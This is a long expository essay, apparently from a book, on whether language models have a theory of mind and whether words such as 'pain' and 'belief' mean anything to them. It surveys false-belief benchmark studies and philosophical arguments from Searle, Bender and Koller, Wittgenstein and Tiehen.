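In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed familiar false-belief stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who can't see inside will think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often failed the altered one, answering as if the person could see only the label.

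Memorisation of the story would explain this, and so would a surface pattern triggered by a label that doesn't match the contents. Strachan and colleagues found near-perfect scores on newly written stories, which count against memorisation. People as well as the GPT models made mistakes on the altered stories, but Strachan and colleagues point out that failure on a story about a transparent container is hard to interpret, because the reader may have stuck to the familiar script or may not have considered that one can see through glass.

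Another of their tests uses stories about social blunders, such as Lisa's remark about the curtains, and asks whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark offensive. The correct answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B did better than people, with a perfect score in all but one run. But when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, this superiority turned out to be illusory. The model may just have been biased towards saying that people don't know things, a simple surface pattern that could pass for insight when every story had the same correct answer.

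De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used altered stories like Ullman's to test models that reason in writing before they answer. They wrote 14 new items, two for each of seven kinds of change, because newer models might have seen Ullman's stories in training. In some, the character had filled the box himself, or a trusted friend had told him what was inside. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude, and ran Claude both with and without its reasoning.

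The models did well on ten of the items. Claude got full marks on all ten when it reasoned first and 7 points out of 10 when it didn't. In one case, without reasoning, it said that a man who had just put toys in a shoebox and then labelled it "nike shoes" himself would believe the box contained shoes. It corrected itself when the experimenters asked why.

Every model except GPT-5 scored zero on the remaining four items. Two had transparent containers, and the other two placed an object on something instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers and none on the other two. In one of those two, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is away Lin moves it onto a suitcase, in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes in. Claude followed the events correctly in its reasoning, but then labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look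 on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues argue that these changes seem trivial to us only because we picture the scene, and that a system working from words has to derive in several steps what we see at a glance. That may be part of the explanation, but judging by its reasoning, Claude seems to have recognised a type of story and not checked whether the usual conclusion applied. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortcut is more useful to a system that needs several steps to work out what Adu can see. De Haan and colleagues don't report how people did on the new items, and given the earlier human failures, we can't assume people would get them all right.

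One benchmark varies the wording of Sally-Anne stories more than usual. On it, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 63% on false beliefs and 66% on true ones. At its highest effort, it scored 99.5% and 28.5%. More reasoning apparently made it more likely to find a false belief whether or not there was one. This did not happen with every model, and the full o1 model's true-belief score rose with effort.

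### "I believe that..."

All these stories are about third parties. In conversation, the beliefs that matter most are often the user's, and models have had particular trouble with those. For *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) wrote 13,000 questions based on 500 true sentences from ten fields and 500 false versions, each with a detail changed. In one type of question, a speaker says he believes something, such as that "octothorpe" is a word for the % sign, and then asks whether he believes it. The answer is yes, because he just said so, even though the octothorpe is the # symbol. GPT-4o answered no and explained the mistake about the symbol.

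Across 15 models, accuracy on questions about the speaker's beliefs was 92.1% when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, such as James or Mary, accuracy was 80.7%. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports on the later journal version of the study, which covers 24 models. The newer models recognised third-person false beliefs 95% of the time, but first-person false beliefs only 62.6% of the time. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on the speaker's true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones.

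These models can attribute a false belief to James, so their errors on the first-person question don't show that they can't represent one. That question also needs no theory of mind, since a program that compared it with the preceding sentence would get every item right. The models seem to fail because developers train them to be accurate and to correct misinformation, and the habit of correcting a user's false statement takes over. James Zou, the senior researcher on the study, makes the stronger claim that the models lack a good mental model of their users. Their scores for third parties suggest a narrower problem, that they have the relevant pattern but fail to apply it to the person they are talking to.

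That still counts against a fully general rule, which would apply to "I" as well as to "James". Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe". This drop is partly understandable, because people who ask whether they really believe something are often expressing doubt, and a thoughtful listener might also hesitate over the answer.

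### Newly written tests for stronger models

Some tests from 2026 use stronger models and depart further from the usual story. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers report a false-belief task in which models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. People's own knowledge of the true location tends to influence such estimates, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no trace of this bias. It gave close to 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief, with varied names, objects and colours, and at every level of reasoning effort. The older GPT-4o gave that container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

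The result could not have come from a memorised text, but a surface pattern could still produce it. The character's belief was false in every condition, so a system that always named the container where she left the object would have done as well as GPT-5.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes tasks in which models had to bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting, instead of answering a question about a story. A link between the word "thinks" and an object's original location is less able to explain success on these tasks, because it is of little use to a player who has to choose a sequence of actions. On the false-belief tasks, the reported differences between the groups imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 36% and 34% of the time, and two older Claude models almost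 never did. Models that do about equally well on the Sally and Anne story can be far apart when they have to use the same idea in a plan.

Researchers can also look past a single correct answer by having the model write down what every character believes. Suppose Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, yet write that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob can't think that, because he doesn't know she moved it. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, built from 895 short stories with 22,343 beliefs.

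When the models had to extract beliefs from a story, the best F1 score was 61.63%. F1 combines the share of the model's listed beliefs that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. When the models were given the beliefs and only had to label them, for example as true or false, or as private or shared, the best accuracy was 85.95%. They had most trouble deciding which facts were available to which character, and an abstract rule about belief depends on this information.

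The extraction scores probably understate the models' ability. A story supports many beliefs, and two careful readers would not list the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after Bawatneh and colleagues checked candidate models against 21 human-annotated stories. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the tested models selecting different beliefs than Claude did.

### Which reading fits the evidence

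Memorisation is the easiest explanation to reject. Models have answered correctly about stories that researchers had only just written, and anyone can inspect OLMo's training data. Memorisation can't explain how models answer questions about Sean's book, though they have surely memorised the Sally and Anne story.

For small open models, the surface pattern explains much of the behaviour, especially the errors after "thinks". But with other wording, some of these models do respond to what a character saw. Their results best fit a weak version of the abstract rule, one that the wording of the question can easily override.

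In GPT-5, the abstract rule seems to be considerably stronger, carrying over to new stories and probably to plans of action. This reading of "schema" best fits the strongest models in these studies, though the flower on the suitcase shows that the rule has gaps. If such gaps meant that a model had only a larger collection of surface patterns, many people would lack the rule too, since they fail some altered stories and lean towards attributing false beliefs when they read "thinks". Someone can know a rule and still sometimes fail to apply it, as when a chess player who knows how knights move overlooks a fork. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released more capable ones since, so these particular gaps may already have closed.

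GPT-5 is weaker evidence about what text alone can teach because its developers also trained it using images, human ratings, and tasks whose results a program could check. The OLMo 2 base model is better evidence because it had neither instruction training nor training on human preferences. It was still among the best of the 41 models at telling what Sean would think.

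## Whether words such as "pain" and "belief" have meaning for a model

The OLMo 2 base model learned from text and can often tell where Sean thinks his book is. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that "thinks" means anything to the model. The sceptic thinks the model has learned which marks tend to follow which, and that all the meaning comes from the people who read its answers. If so, its statements about minds could express at most formal knowledge. Natural language processing researchers were divided on the general question in a 2022 survey mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). About half thought that text alone could be enough for a model to understand language in more than a trivial way.

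### The Chinese room and the octopus

John Searle published the best-known version of the sceptic's argument in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer also just applies rules to the shapes of symbols.

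In one of Searle's sample stories, a customer gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant. If someone outside the Chinese room asked how the customer felt, Searle could pass back the character for "angry". He has no doubt been angry himself, but he has no way of connecting that feeling with the character. So having had a feeling is not enough to understand a word for it. The thought experiment can't settle whether having had the feeling is necessary.

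Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outside the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still understand no Chinese. But nobody could memorise all the rules needed to converse in Chinese, or carry them out in a lifetime, so our intuition about what such a person would understand may not be reliable.

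Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected it to manage small talk but fail if she asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such requests plausibly. They therefore drop the prediction of failure and ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even if the castaways never noticed the change.

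The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A model trained on text receives only form, that is, marks in a certain order.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside it. For Bender and Koller this is the speaker's communicative intent, or what she wants to get across.
3. The order of the marks does not determine that relation.
4. So a model that receives only form can't learn what words mean.
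5. So the words it produces have meaning only for the people who read them.

Premise 1 is no longer true of most leading models, but it is close to true of the OLMo 2 base model. The argument is still useful for working out what text can and can't provide.

### What the octopus would lack

Suppose Ruth, one of the castaways, sends the message "I waited on the beach until dark. I was so disappointed." What does the octopus fail to understand about the word "disappointed"?

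Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, discuss Bender and Koller's (2020) thought experiment about an octopus that learns English only by intercepting people's messages. The octopus's skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut from several objects. The equivalent test for "disappointed" would be to pick out the disappointed person from several people. The octopus probably couldn't do this from their faces, since it has never seen a disappointed expression.

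But the octopus could connect the word "disappointed" with some effects of disappointment, because disappointed people send messages through the cable and their disappointment affects what they send. It can't do the same with "coconut", because no coconut ever passes through the cable. Suppose Ruth's neighbour promises to light a fire at sunset and forgets. Her replies become short and slow, and a day later she writes that she was disappointed. After enough such episodes, the octopus could predict the word from the short replies. The neighbour is in nearly the same position, because he too has only the telegraph messages as evidence.

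That leaves three things the neighbour has and the octopus lacks. He knows many other signs of disappointment from his life before the shipwreck. He can probably guess what Ruth wants from telling him, perhaps an apology, because he has complained to people himself. He has also been disappointed. The first two are matters of degree, and more messages would give the octopus some of what it lacks. The third affects what the word means only if meaning depends on experience.

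Detecting disappointment is also different from having a word for it. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but few people would say that its beep is a word for smoke. So the sceptic can accept that the octopus picks up real effects of Ruth's feelings and still hold that its signals mean nothing.

### Meaning through relations to other words

Piantadosi and Hill reject premise 2, which they say Bender and Koller assume without demonstrating. Words such as "justice" and "wit" have no object anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" couldn't have one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on the usual paper squares, because we would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very large parcels. It would count as a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role or inferential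 role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and concepts.

"Disappointed" fits an inferential-role view of meaning well. If Ruth is disappointed that the boat didn't come, she believes that it didn't come, she wanted it to, and she probably thought it might. If it passed by because she forgot to light the signal, she might also feel regret. If she had been dreading the boat, she would be relieved instead. On this view, a speaker who draws such conclusions in new cases has much of the word's meaning. Having often been disappointed would not give her that meaning if she couldn't draw them.

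Whether words such as "pain" and "belief" have meaning for a model is partly an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't tell what a model means from its training data or architecture, only from how its internal states relate to one another. They think text could teach a model the right relations because human concepts produced the text, much as people worked out a theory of gravity from the movements it produced in the moon. They don't claim that a model's concepts match ours, and they allow that reference is part of the meaning of some words.

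Relations between words may not be enough to give them meaning, though. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of words could be equally coherent, and something has to determine which of them fits our world. Suppose we swapped every pleasant term with its unpleasant counterpart, such as "hope" with "dread", "relieved" with "disappointed", and "smile" with "frown". Many of the old relations would survive. For example, "disappointed" would still go with a "hope" that did not come true. A learner who knew only the relations might struggle to tell which words were for bad feelings. Real languages are less symmetrical than this, and text offers more clues, for instance that disappointed people rarely celebrate, but that clue is also a relation between words.

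People can connect mental words to things outside the network of words, such as how a feeling feels or what it makes them do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferential theories of meaning require some interaction with the world. Someone who has learned the word "cat" can say "this is a cat" when she sees one, and can act when she hears the word. For "disappointed", the equivalent might be saying the word when she sees someone's face fall, and then trying to console them. A related theory defines mental terms by the causes and effects of the states they name, so a speaker would need to understand those causes and effects as well as the words.

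### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a speaker's words are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea, known as externalism, to language models.

They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. A history of use connects the word on Luke's page to the mathematician. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because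 their tracks have no such history.

Speakers also rely on experts. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis only affects joints, so the patient's belief is false, but it is still about arthritis. The same is true of words for mental conditions. Someone who thinks schizophrenia is a split personality is still talking about schizophrenia when she says her uncle has it.

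If this is right, premise 1 misdescribes the training text, which consists of words that people have used to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can give a model's words their reference even if the model has no access to it. Bender and Koller mainly argued that a model can't learn the relation between words and what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words have that relation, as Luke's word does even though he doesn't know its history. So even if step 4 were true, step 5 would not follow.

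Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. Belonging to the community may require certain intentions. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, as Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Mandelkern and Linzen reject any version of this condition that requires explicit thoughts about reference, because small children would fail it. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to use words as everyone else does. It is uncertain whether a model can have even that, since some philosophers think that intending anything requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

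They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write about Peano, most of us would say that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is a poor stand-in for a model when it comes to mental words. One of his messages is "Get me out of here!", and he has presumably been bored and frightened, so what he means by "frightened" may depend partly on his own fear.

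People born unable to feel physical pain are a closer comparison, at least for the word "pain". They learn the word from others, and when one of them says that her sister is in pain, nobody thinks she is talking about something else. She may misjudge how much it hurts, but on an externalist account, her word refers to the same sensation as her sister's does.

### Libraries and invented names

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare language models to libraries and printing presses, cultural technologies that pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or aims of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether this comparison can explain why a model's sentences seem meaningful.

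If a photocopier copies a diary page that reads "I was so disappointed", the words on the copy mean what they meant in the diary, even if the machine made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. The meaning of a language model's output is harder to explain, because models also write sentences that nobody has written before.

If a program copied single words at random from old books, each word would keep its meaning. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald would not count the result as a meaningful sentence, because only luck brought the words together. A language model, however, is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this sensitivity binds the words into a meaningful sentence. So the reply about the curt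 message could mean that the friend feels let down, even if no state of the model were about her. It would mean this whether or not it was true, since intelligible sentences can be false.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for them, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't have come from the training text if, as seems likely, nobody had ever used the name for him.

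A user could also ask a model to coin a word for a feeling, such as the small letdown of seeing a friend start to type a reply and then stop. Suppose the model offers "dotfall" and then uses it aptly in new stories. Even if "dotfall" is just short for a description whose words all have inherited meanings, somebody or something still has to make it stand for that description.

Lederman and Mahowald look for a person who could give meaning to the names a model invents. The raters who helped to train the model could be responsible, but a model without such training can probably invent names too. The developers' intentions don't seem to matter, because one team might build a model to chat and another might build an identical model to measure how probable sentences are. A random process could generate the request, so there might be no user whose intentions matter. They consider the reader the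 most promising option for the library view, but a reader can also find meaning in marks the wind has made in the sand, even though those marks have no meaning of their own.

The other possibility is that the model intends the new name to refer to something. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions, but they don't claim that the view is true.

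Most readers should probably become only modestly more confident that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald present a single transcript with an invented name, "Marion Starlight". They also describe a stricter test, in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters and then names its parts, but say only that they expect models to pass it. Someone who thinks that having intentions requires more than behaving in ways that intentions usefully explain will see the transcript as only an impressive piece of text.

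### What could ground a model's vectors

The sceptic may grant that the model's words have meaning in the way a photocopy's do, but ask whether anything inside the model has meaning. In 1990 Stevan Harnad called a version of this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters she can't read, so she never learns what any of them stand for. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of a vector grounding problem. The vectors for "sad" and "disappointed" may lie close together because people use the words in similar ways, but this closeness doesn't seem to make either vector about a feeling.

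"Grounding" can mean linking a word to sights and movements, to other words, to a database, or to what two speakers both take for granted. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that each of these links one representation to another, which leaves open how any representation is about the world. The model needs referential grounding, a link between a representation and the thing it represents. Adding a camera would therefore not automatically solve the problem, since the images would need grounding too.

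According to the abstract of the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state has referential grounding if it carries information about something in the world and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models can meet both conditions. A model gets its information about the world indirectly, as most people do with enriched uranium. They know of it only from others, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium. Training can provide the history of selection, since when developers train a model to give accurate answers, the internal states that help it do so survive because of the information they carry.

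The first condition seems easier to meet for feelings than for uranium, because what people feel directly affects what they write. The second is harder, because a rater can look up a claim about uranium but can't look up whether a user's friend feels let down. The rater has never met the friend, and will probably approve of whatever sounds perceptive or kind. Such training may select for states that carry information about what raters find plausible, which would overlap with information about feelings only as far as the raters are good judges of people.

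Text prediction might do better in this respect. In a novel, a character's false belief affects what she does twenty pages later, so a state that tracked her belief would help the model predict the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and comes to encode the board's state. Beliefs in novels are much less orderly than positions on a board, and the characters who hold them are fictional.

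Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour, so the account would give them content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't think that a state with content implies a mind, understanding or consciousness. But for the same reason, their account would not show that a model knows anything about disappointment.

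### "Belief" and "red"

A parent can teach a child the word "red" by pointing at a tomato, but nobody can point at a belief. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, say that we attribute such unobservable states to one another because this helps us predict what people will do. If speakers had to perceive what a word stands for in order to mean something by it, no human could mean anything by "belief" when talking about other people. So a model's lack of perceptual contact with beliefs can't by itself show that the word means nothing to it.

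A child learning the word "belief" has two things to go on besides language. She sees people look for their keys in the wrong drawer, and she has beliefs of her own, some of which have turned out to be wrong. A model trained on text has only descriptions of such searches, and if it has no beliefs, it can't learn the word from its own case either. "Belief" is therefore easier for the model than "red" in only one respect, which is that the child has never seen a belief either.

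The contrast is also weaker because text contains a good deal of information about colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 colour words together with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen. GPT-3 then gave good numbers for colour words not among the examples, which suggests that it had already learned from text how the colours relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a match in structure between a model's internal states and colours isn't enough to make those states about colours, because such matches are easy to find between almost any two sets of things.

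Blind children offer a human comparison. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl who had been blind from birth and used the word "look" from an early age. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands instead of her head. She connected the word with exploring by touch when it applied to her, but she also came to understand that sighted people see things from a distance. She learned much of what a mental word means without having the experience it describes. Unlike a model, however, she had hands and other senses, and lived with people who could see.

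Mental words also differ in how much they seem to involve feeling. Believing that the shop closes at six hardly feels like anything. Disappointment usually feels like something, and it is hard to see what would be left of pain without the feeling. If lacking the experience keeps a model from understanding any mental word, "pain" is the most likely candidate.

### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether private experience fixes the meaning of even the word "pain". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, and some might be empty. If "beetle" still had a use in their common language, that use could not depend on what was in any particular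 box.

The boxes stand for our minds and the beetle for pain. Many people think they learned what "pain" means by attending to their own feeling and naming it. Wittgenstein argues that if the word worked like this, the feeling would make no difference to the language we share. He suggests instead that when a child falls and cries, adults teach her exclamations and later sentences, which take the place of crying. On this view, the word gets its meaning from its role in a common life in which people hurt themselves, complain and look after one another.

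Wittgenstein compared a private sensation to a beetle in a box that only its owner can see, and argued that the contents of the box don't matter to the meaning of "pain". A model's box is presumably empty, but on this view that alone doesn't stop the word from having meaning for it. However, Wittgenstein thought people use "pain" not only in sentences but together with wincing, limping and fetching a bandage, which a model trained on text has only read about. "I'm in pain" is the hardest case, because he suggested that the sentence replaces crying, and a model has no crying to replace. "She is in pain" is easier, since people say this on the basis of what others do and say. Nearly all the mentalizing statements at issue here are likewise about others.

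A common objection to Wittgenstein's beetle analogy is that it leaves out how pain feels. When a patient tells her dentist that it hurts, she is talking about a sensation she wants to stop, not about her place in a practice of wincing and complaining. Wittgenstein denied that he was treating the sensation as nothing. He rejected the picture in which "pain" names a private object as "beetle" names the thing in the box. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. Kripke, for example, argued that pain is the feeling itself, so anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas something could feel like heat without being heat.

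If Kripke is right about this, "pain" refers to a feeling, and on his account of reference, speakers could pass the word on to someone who had never had that feeling, as they pass on "Peano" to people who never met him. A model's word "pain" could therefore refer to something the model has never felt. The objection about how pain feels is more damaging to a purely inferential account, because someone might master all the inferences and still leave the feeling out. Even then, the gap could be in her understanding of pain and not in what her word refers to. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, grants models functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them embodied, experiential understanding.

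### From meaning to knowledge

A sentence can express knowledge only if it has meaning. If ants happened to trace "Anna feels let down" in the sand, their tracks would express no knowledge of Anna, even if she did feel let down.

The arguments from form don't show that models fail this condition. A model's use of "disappointed" is inherited from human speakers, and that is probably enough to make its sentence meaningful, at least in the way a photocopied diary is. It is less certain that anything inside the model also has that meaning, and the case for it depends on contested views about intentions and about what gives a state content.

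A speaker's words can fully refer even when the speaker knows very little. Luke refers to Peano, but what he says about him is wrong. Even if it had been true, he would have had only one line of text to support it. Similarly, a model could use "let down" with its ordinary meaning but apply it to this friend only because people in stories often feel let down. To find out whether it had a better reason, we would need to know what it had worked out about her from the plan for Sunday and her two short sentences.

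## Whether a model grasps mental states as causes of behaviour

The reply about the curt message says that the friend feels let down "because she thought you would call". This causal claim implies that her expectation helped produce the feeling, and that she wouldn't have minded the silence on Sunday if she hadn't expected a call. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026) argues that language models can write such a sentence but can't understand it, because they have no grasp of causation. He accepts that the words have their conventional meaning, and he takes no stand on whether models are conscious or form intentions. But he denies that any state of a model can be about a mental state. If he is right, no mentalizing statement by a model expresses intentional knowledge.

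His argument has roughly these steps:

1. No system can learn causal relations from statistical associations alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models learn from associations alone and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So they don't understand causal relations.
4. Theory of mind is a causal theory. It concerns what produces mental states and what they produce in turn.
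5. So language models have no theory of mind.
6. Anything without a theory of mind lacks the concepts of belief, desire, pain and other mental states.
7. So language models lack these concepts.

The same reasoning implies that models don't understand why a badly stacked pile of blocks falls over, because our everyday grasp of physics is plausibly causal too. Tiehen accepts this implication.

### Praying for rain

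The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides claims about the world into three levels. The lowest level, association, covers claims about how probable one thing is when we observe another, written P(y | x). Tiehen's example comes from church records kept in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. The chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher when the local church had held prayers for rain within the past month (about 17% rather than 10%, for example). The economists who analysed the records think this is because droughts made people pray and droughts in this region tend to end in rain, not because prayer brought the rain.

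Claims at the second level concern interventions. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to set x. Suppose a priest in Murcia prays tonight because he wants rain to cancel tomorrow's softball game. His prayer doesn't create a drought, so on the economists' account it makes rain no more likely, even though seeing a church pray is good evidence of rain.

The third level covers counterfactuals, which say how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. If the drought explanation is right, it would have rained even if the church had not prayed. The "because" in the reply about the friend also implies a counterfactual, that she would have felt differently if she had expected nothing.

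The correlation between prayer and rain fits the drought explanation, but it would fit equally well with the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. Pearl holds that facts about associations never determine the causal facts by themselves. He sometimes quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "No causes in, no causes out". He says that programmers could get around the problem by building causal assumptions into a system. Tiehen mentions that some researchers, such as Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, are more optimistic about what language models can learn about causes, but he mostly assumes Pearl's view and works out what follows from it.

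### Defining "pain" by its causes and effects

To show why someone needs a grasp of causation to understand "pain", Tiehen uses a method for defining theoretical terms that David Lewis developed from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. He starts with a toy theory of the mind that makes just three claims: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. The method joins these claims together and replaces each mental word with a variable:

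There are an x and a y such that bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting.

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. "Pain" then means whatever plays the role of x, and "anxiety" whatever plays the role of y. Someone who had never come across either word could learn both from this sentence, and perhaps a machine could too. But the sentence contains the word "causes", which the method doesn't define, so a learner with no idea of causation couldn't learn either word this way.

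Replacing "causes" with "often goes with" shows what such a learner would miss. Bodily damage often goes with bruises, and bruises often go with anxiety, since whatever bruised someone probably also hurt them. A bruise would then fit the role of x about as well as pain does. But it doesn't fit the original sentence, because the anxiety is caused mostly by the pain.

The sixth step, from having no theory of mind to having no concepts of mental states, is open to a different objection. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis despite having a false theory about where it occurs. Perhaps a model could have the concept of pain in the same way, by relying on people who understand pain better. Tiehen leaves this dispute aside. But the patient knew that arthritis was an ailment and that it made him hurt, so his case doesn't show that someone could have the concept with no causal understanding.

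### The myth of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars imagines a community whose members can talk about public behaviour but have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, proposes that people act as they do because of inner episodes that nobody has observed, much as a physicist proposes unseen particles. The others learn his theory and use it to explain one another's behaviour, and later to report their own thoughts. Sellars calls the story a myth because he doesn't claim it happened. He uses it to show that our mental concepts could have begun as part of a theory about hidden causes.

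Tiehen thinks children also have to infer hidden causes. A child can see Joanna crying but can't see her pain. Experiments by Alison Gopnik and her colleagues suggest that young children are good at such inferences. When two things vary together, but changing either one doesn't change the other, children infer that something unseen is affecting both.

Tiehen argues that a language model does not need to infer unobserved mental states, as people do, because the words for those states appear in its text. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to observe as the word "crying". The model can learn which words go together and use that to answer questions about Sally's marble. Tiehen adds that children would never need a theory of mind if they could see Joanna's pain as plainly as words on a page.

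That describes the sentence about Joanna well, but a lot of text leaves out the mental word. The message "I'm fine. Talk whenever." can convey disappointment without naming it. A novelist may leave a character's jealousy unnamed for five chapters while it affects nearly everything he does. To predict what he does next, a model has to work from his words and actions, as a human reader does. It might still do this by association, if curt messages are often followed by words like "hurt", but it can't rely on the text to name the mental state.

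Children aren't quite in Jones's position either, because they grow up among people who already have his theory and who tell them that Grandma is sad or that the baby wants milk. The studies of deaf children and of signers in Nicaragua suggest that such talk helps children understand minds. So access to words for mental states doesn't keep a learner from acquiring a theory of mind. Tiehen's case depends on his claim that models get only associations from those words.

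### Whether models learn only from associations

Unlike the Murcia records, texts also include accounts of what people tried and how it turned out. A novelist describes how an apology calmed someone down, and a medical journal reports that researchers gave half the patients a sugar pill. Suppose a chronicler in Murcia had recorded that for twenty years the bishop tossed a coin each month to decide whether the church would pray. If the drought explanation is right, rain would have been about as common after heads as after tails. A system that learned only associations could learn this pattern too. The probability of rain given that a coin toss led to prayer is an ordinary conditional probability, but it equals the probability of rain if someone intervened to make the church pray.

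Pearl could reply that the system wouldn't know what was special about the coin. To apply the lesson elsewhere, it would have to recognise that coin tosses and medical trials both separate an event from its usual causes, which is already a causal idea. Most reports of what people did are also less informative than trials. For example, people tend to apologise when they expect forgiveness, which may be part of why forgiveness follows apologies. These are good reasons to doubt that learning about causes from text is easy, but they don't show that a network can't come to treat trials and coin tosses alike. We would have to examine a particular network to find out whether it does.

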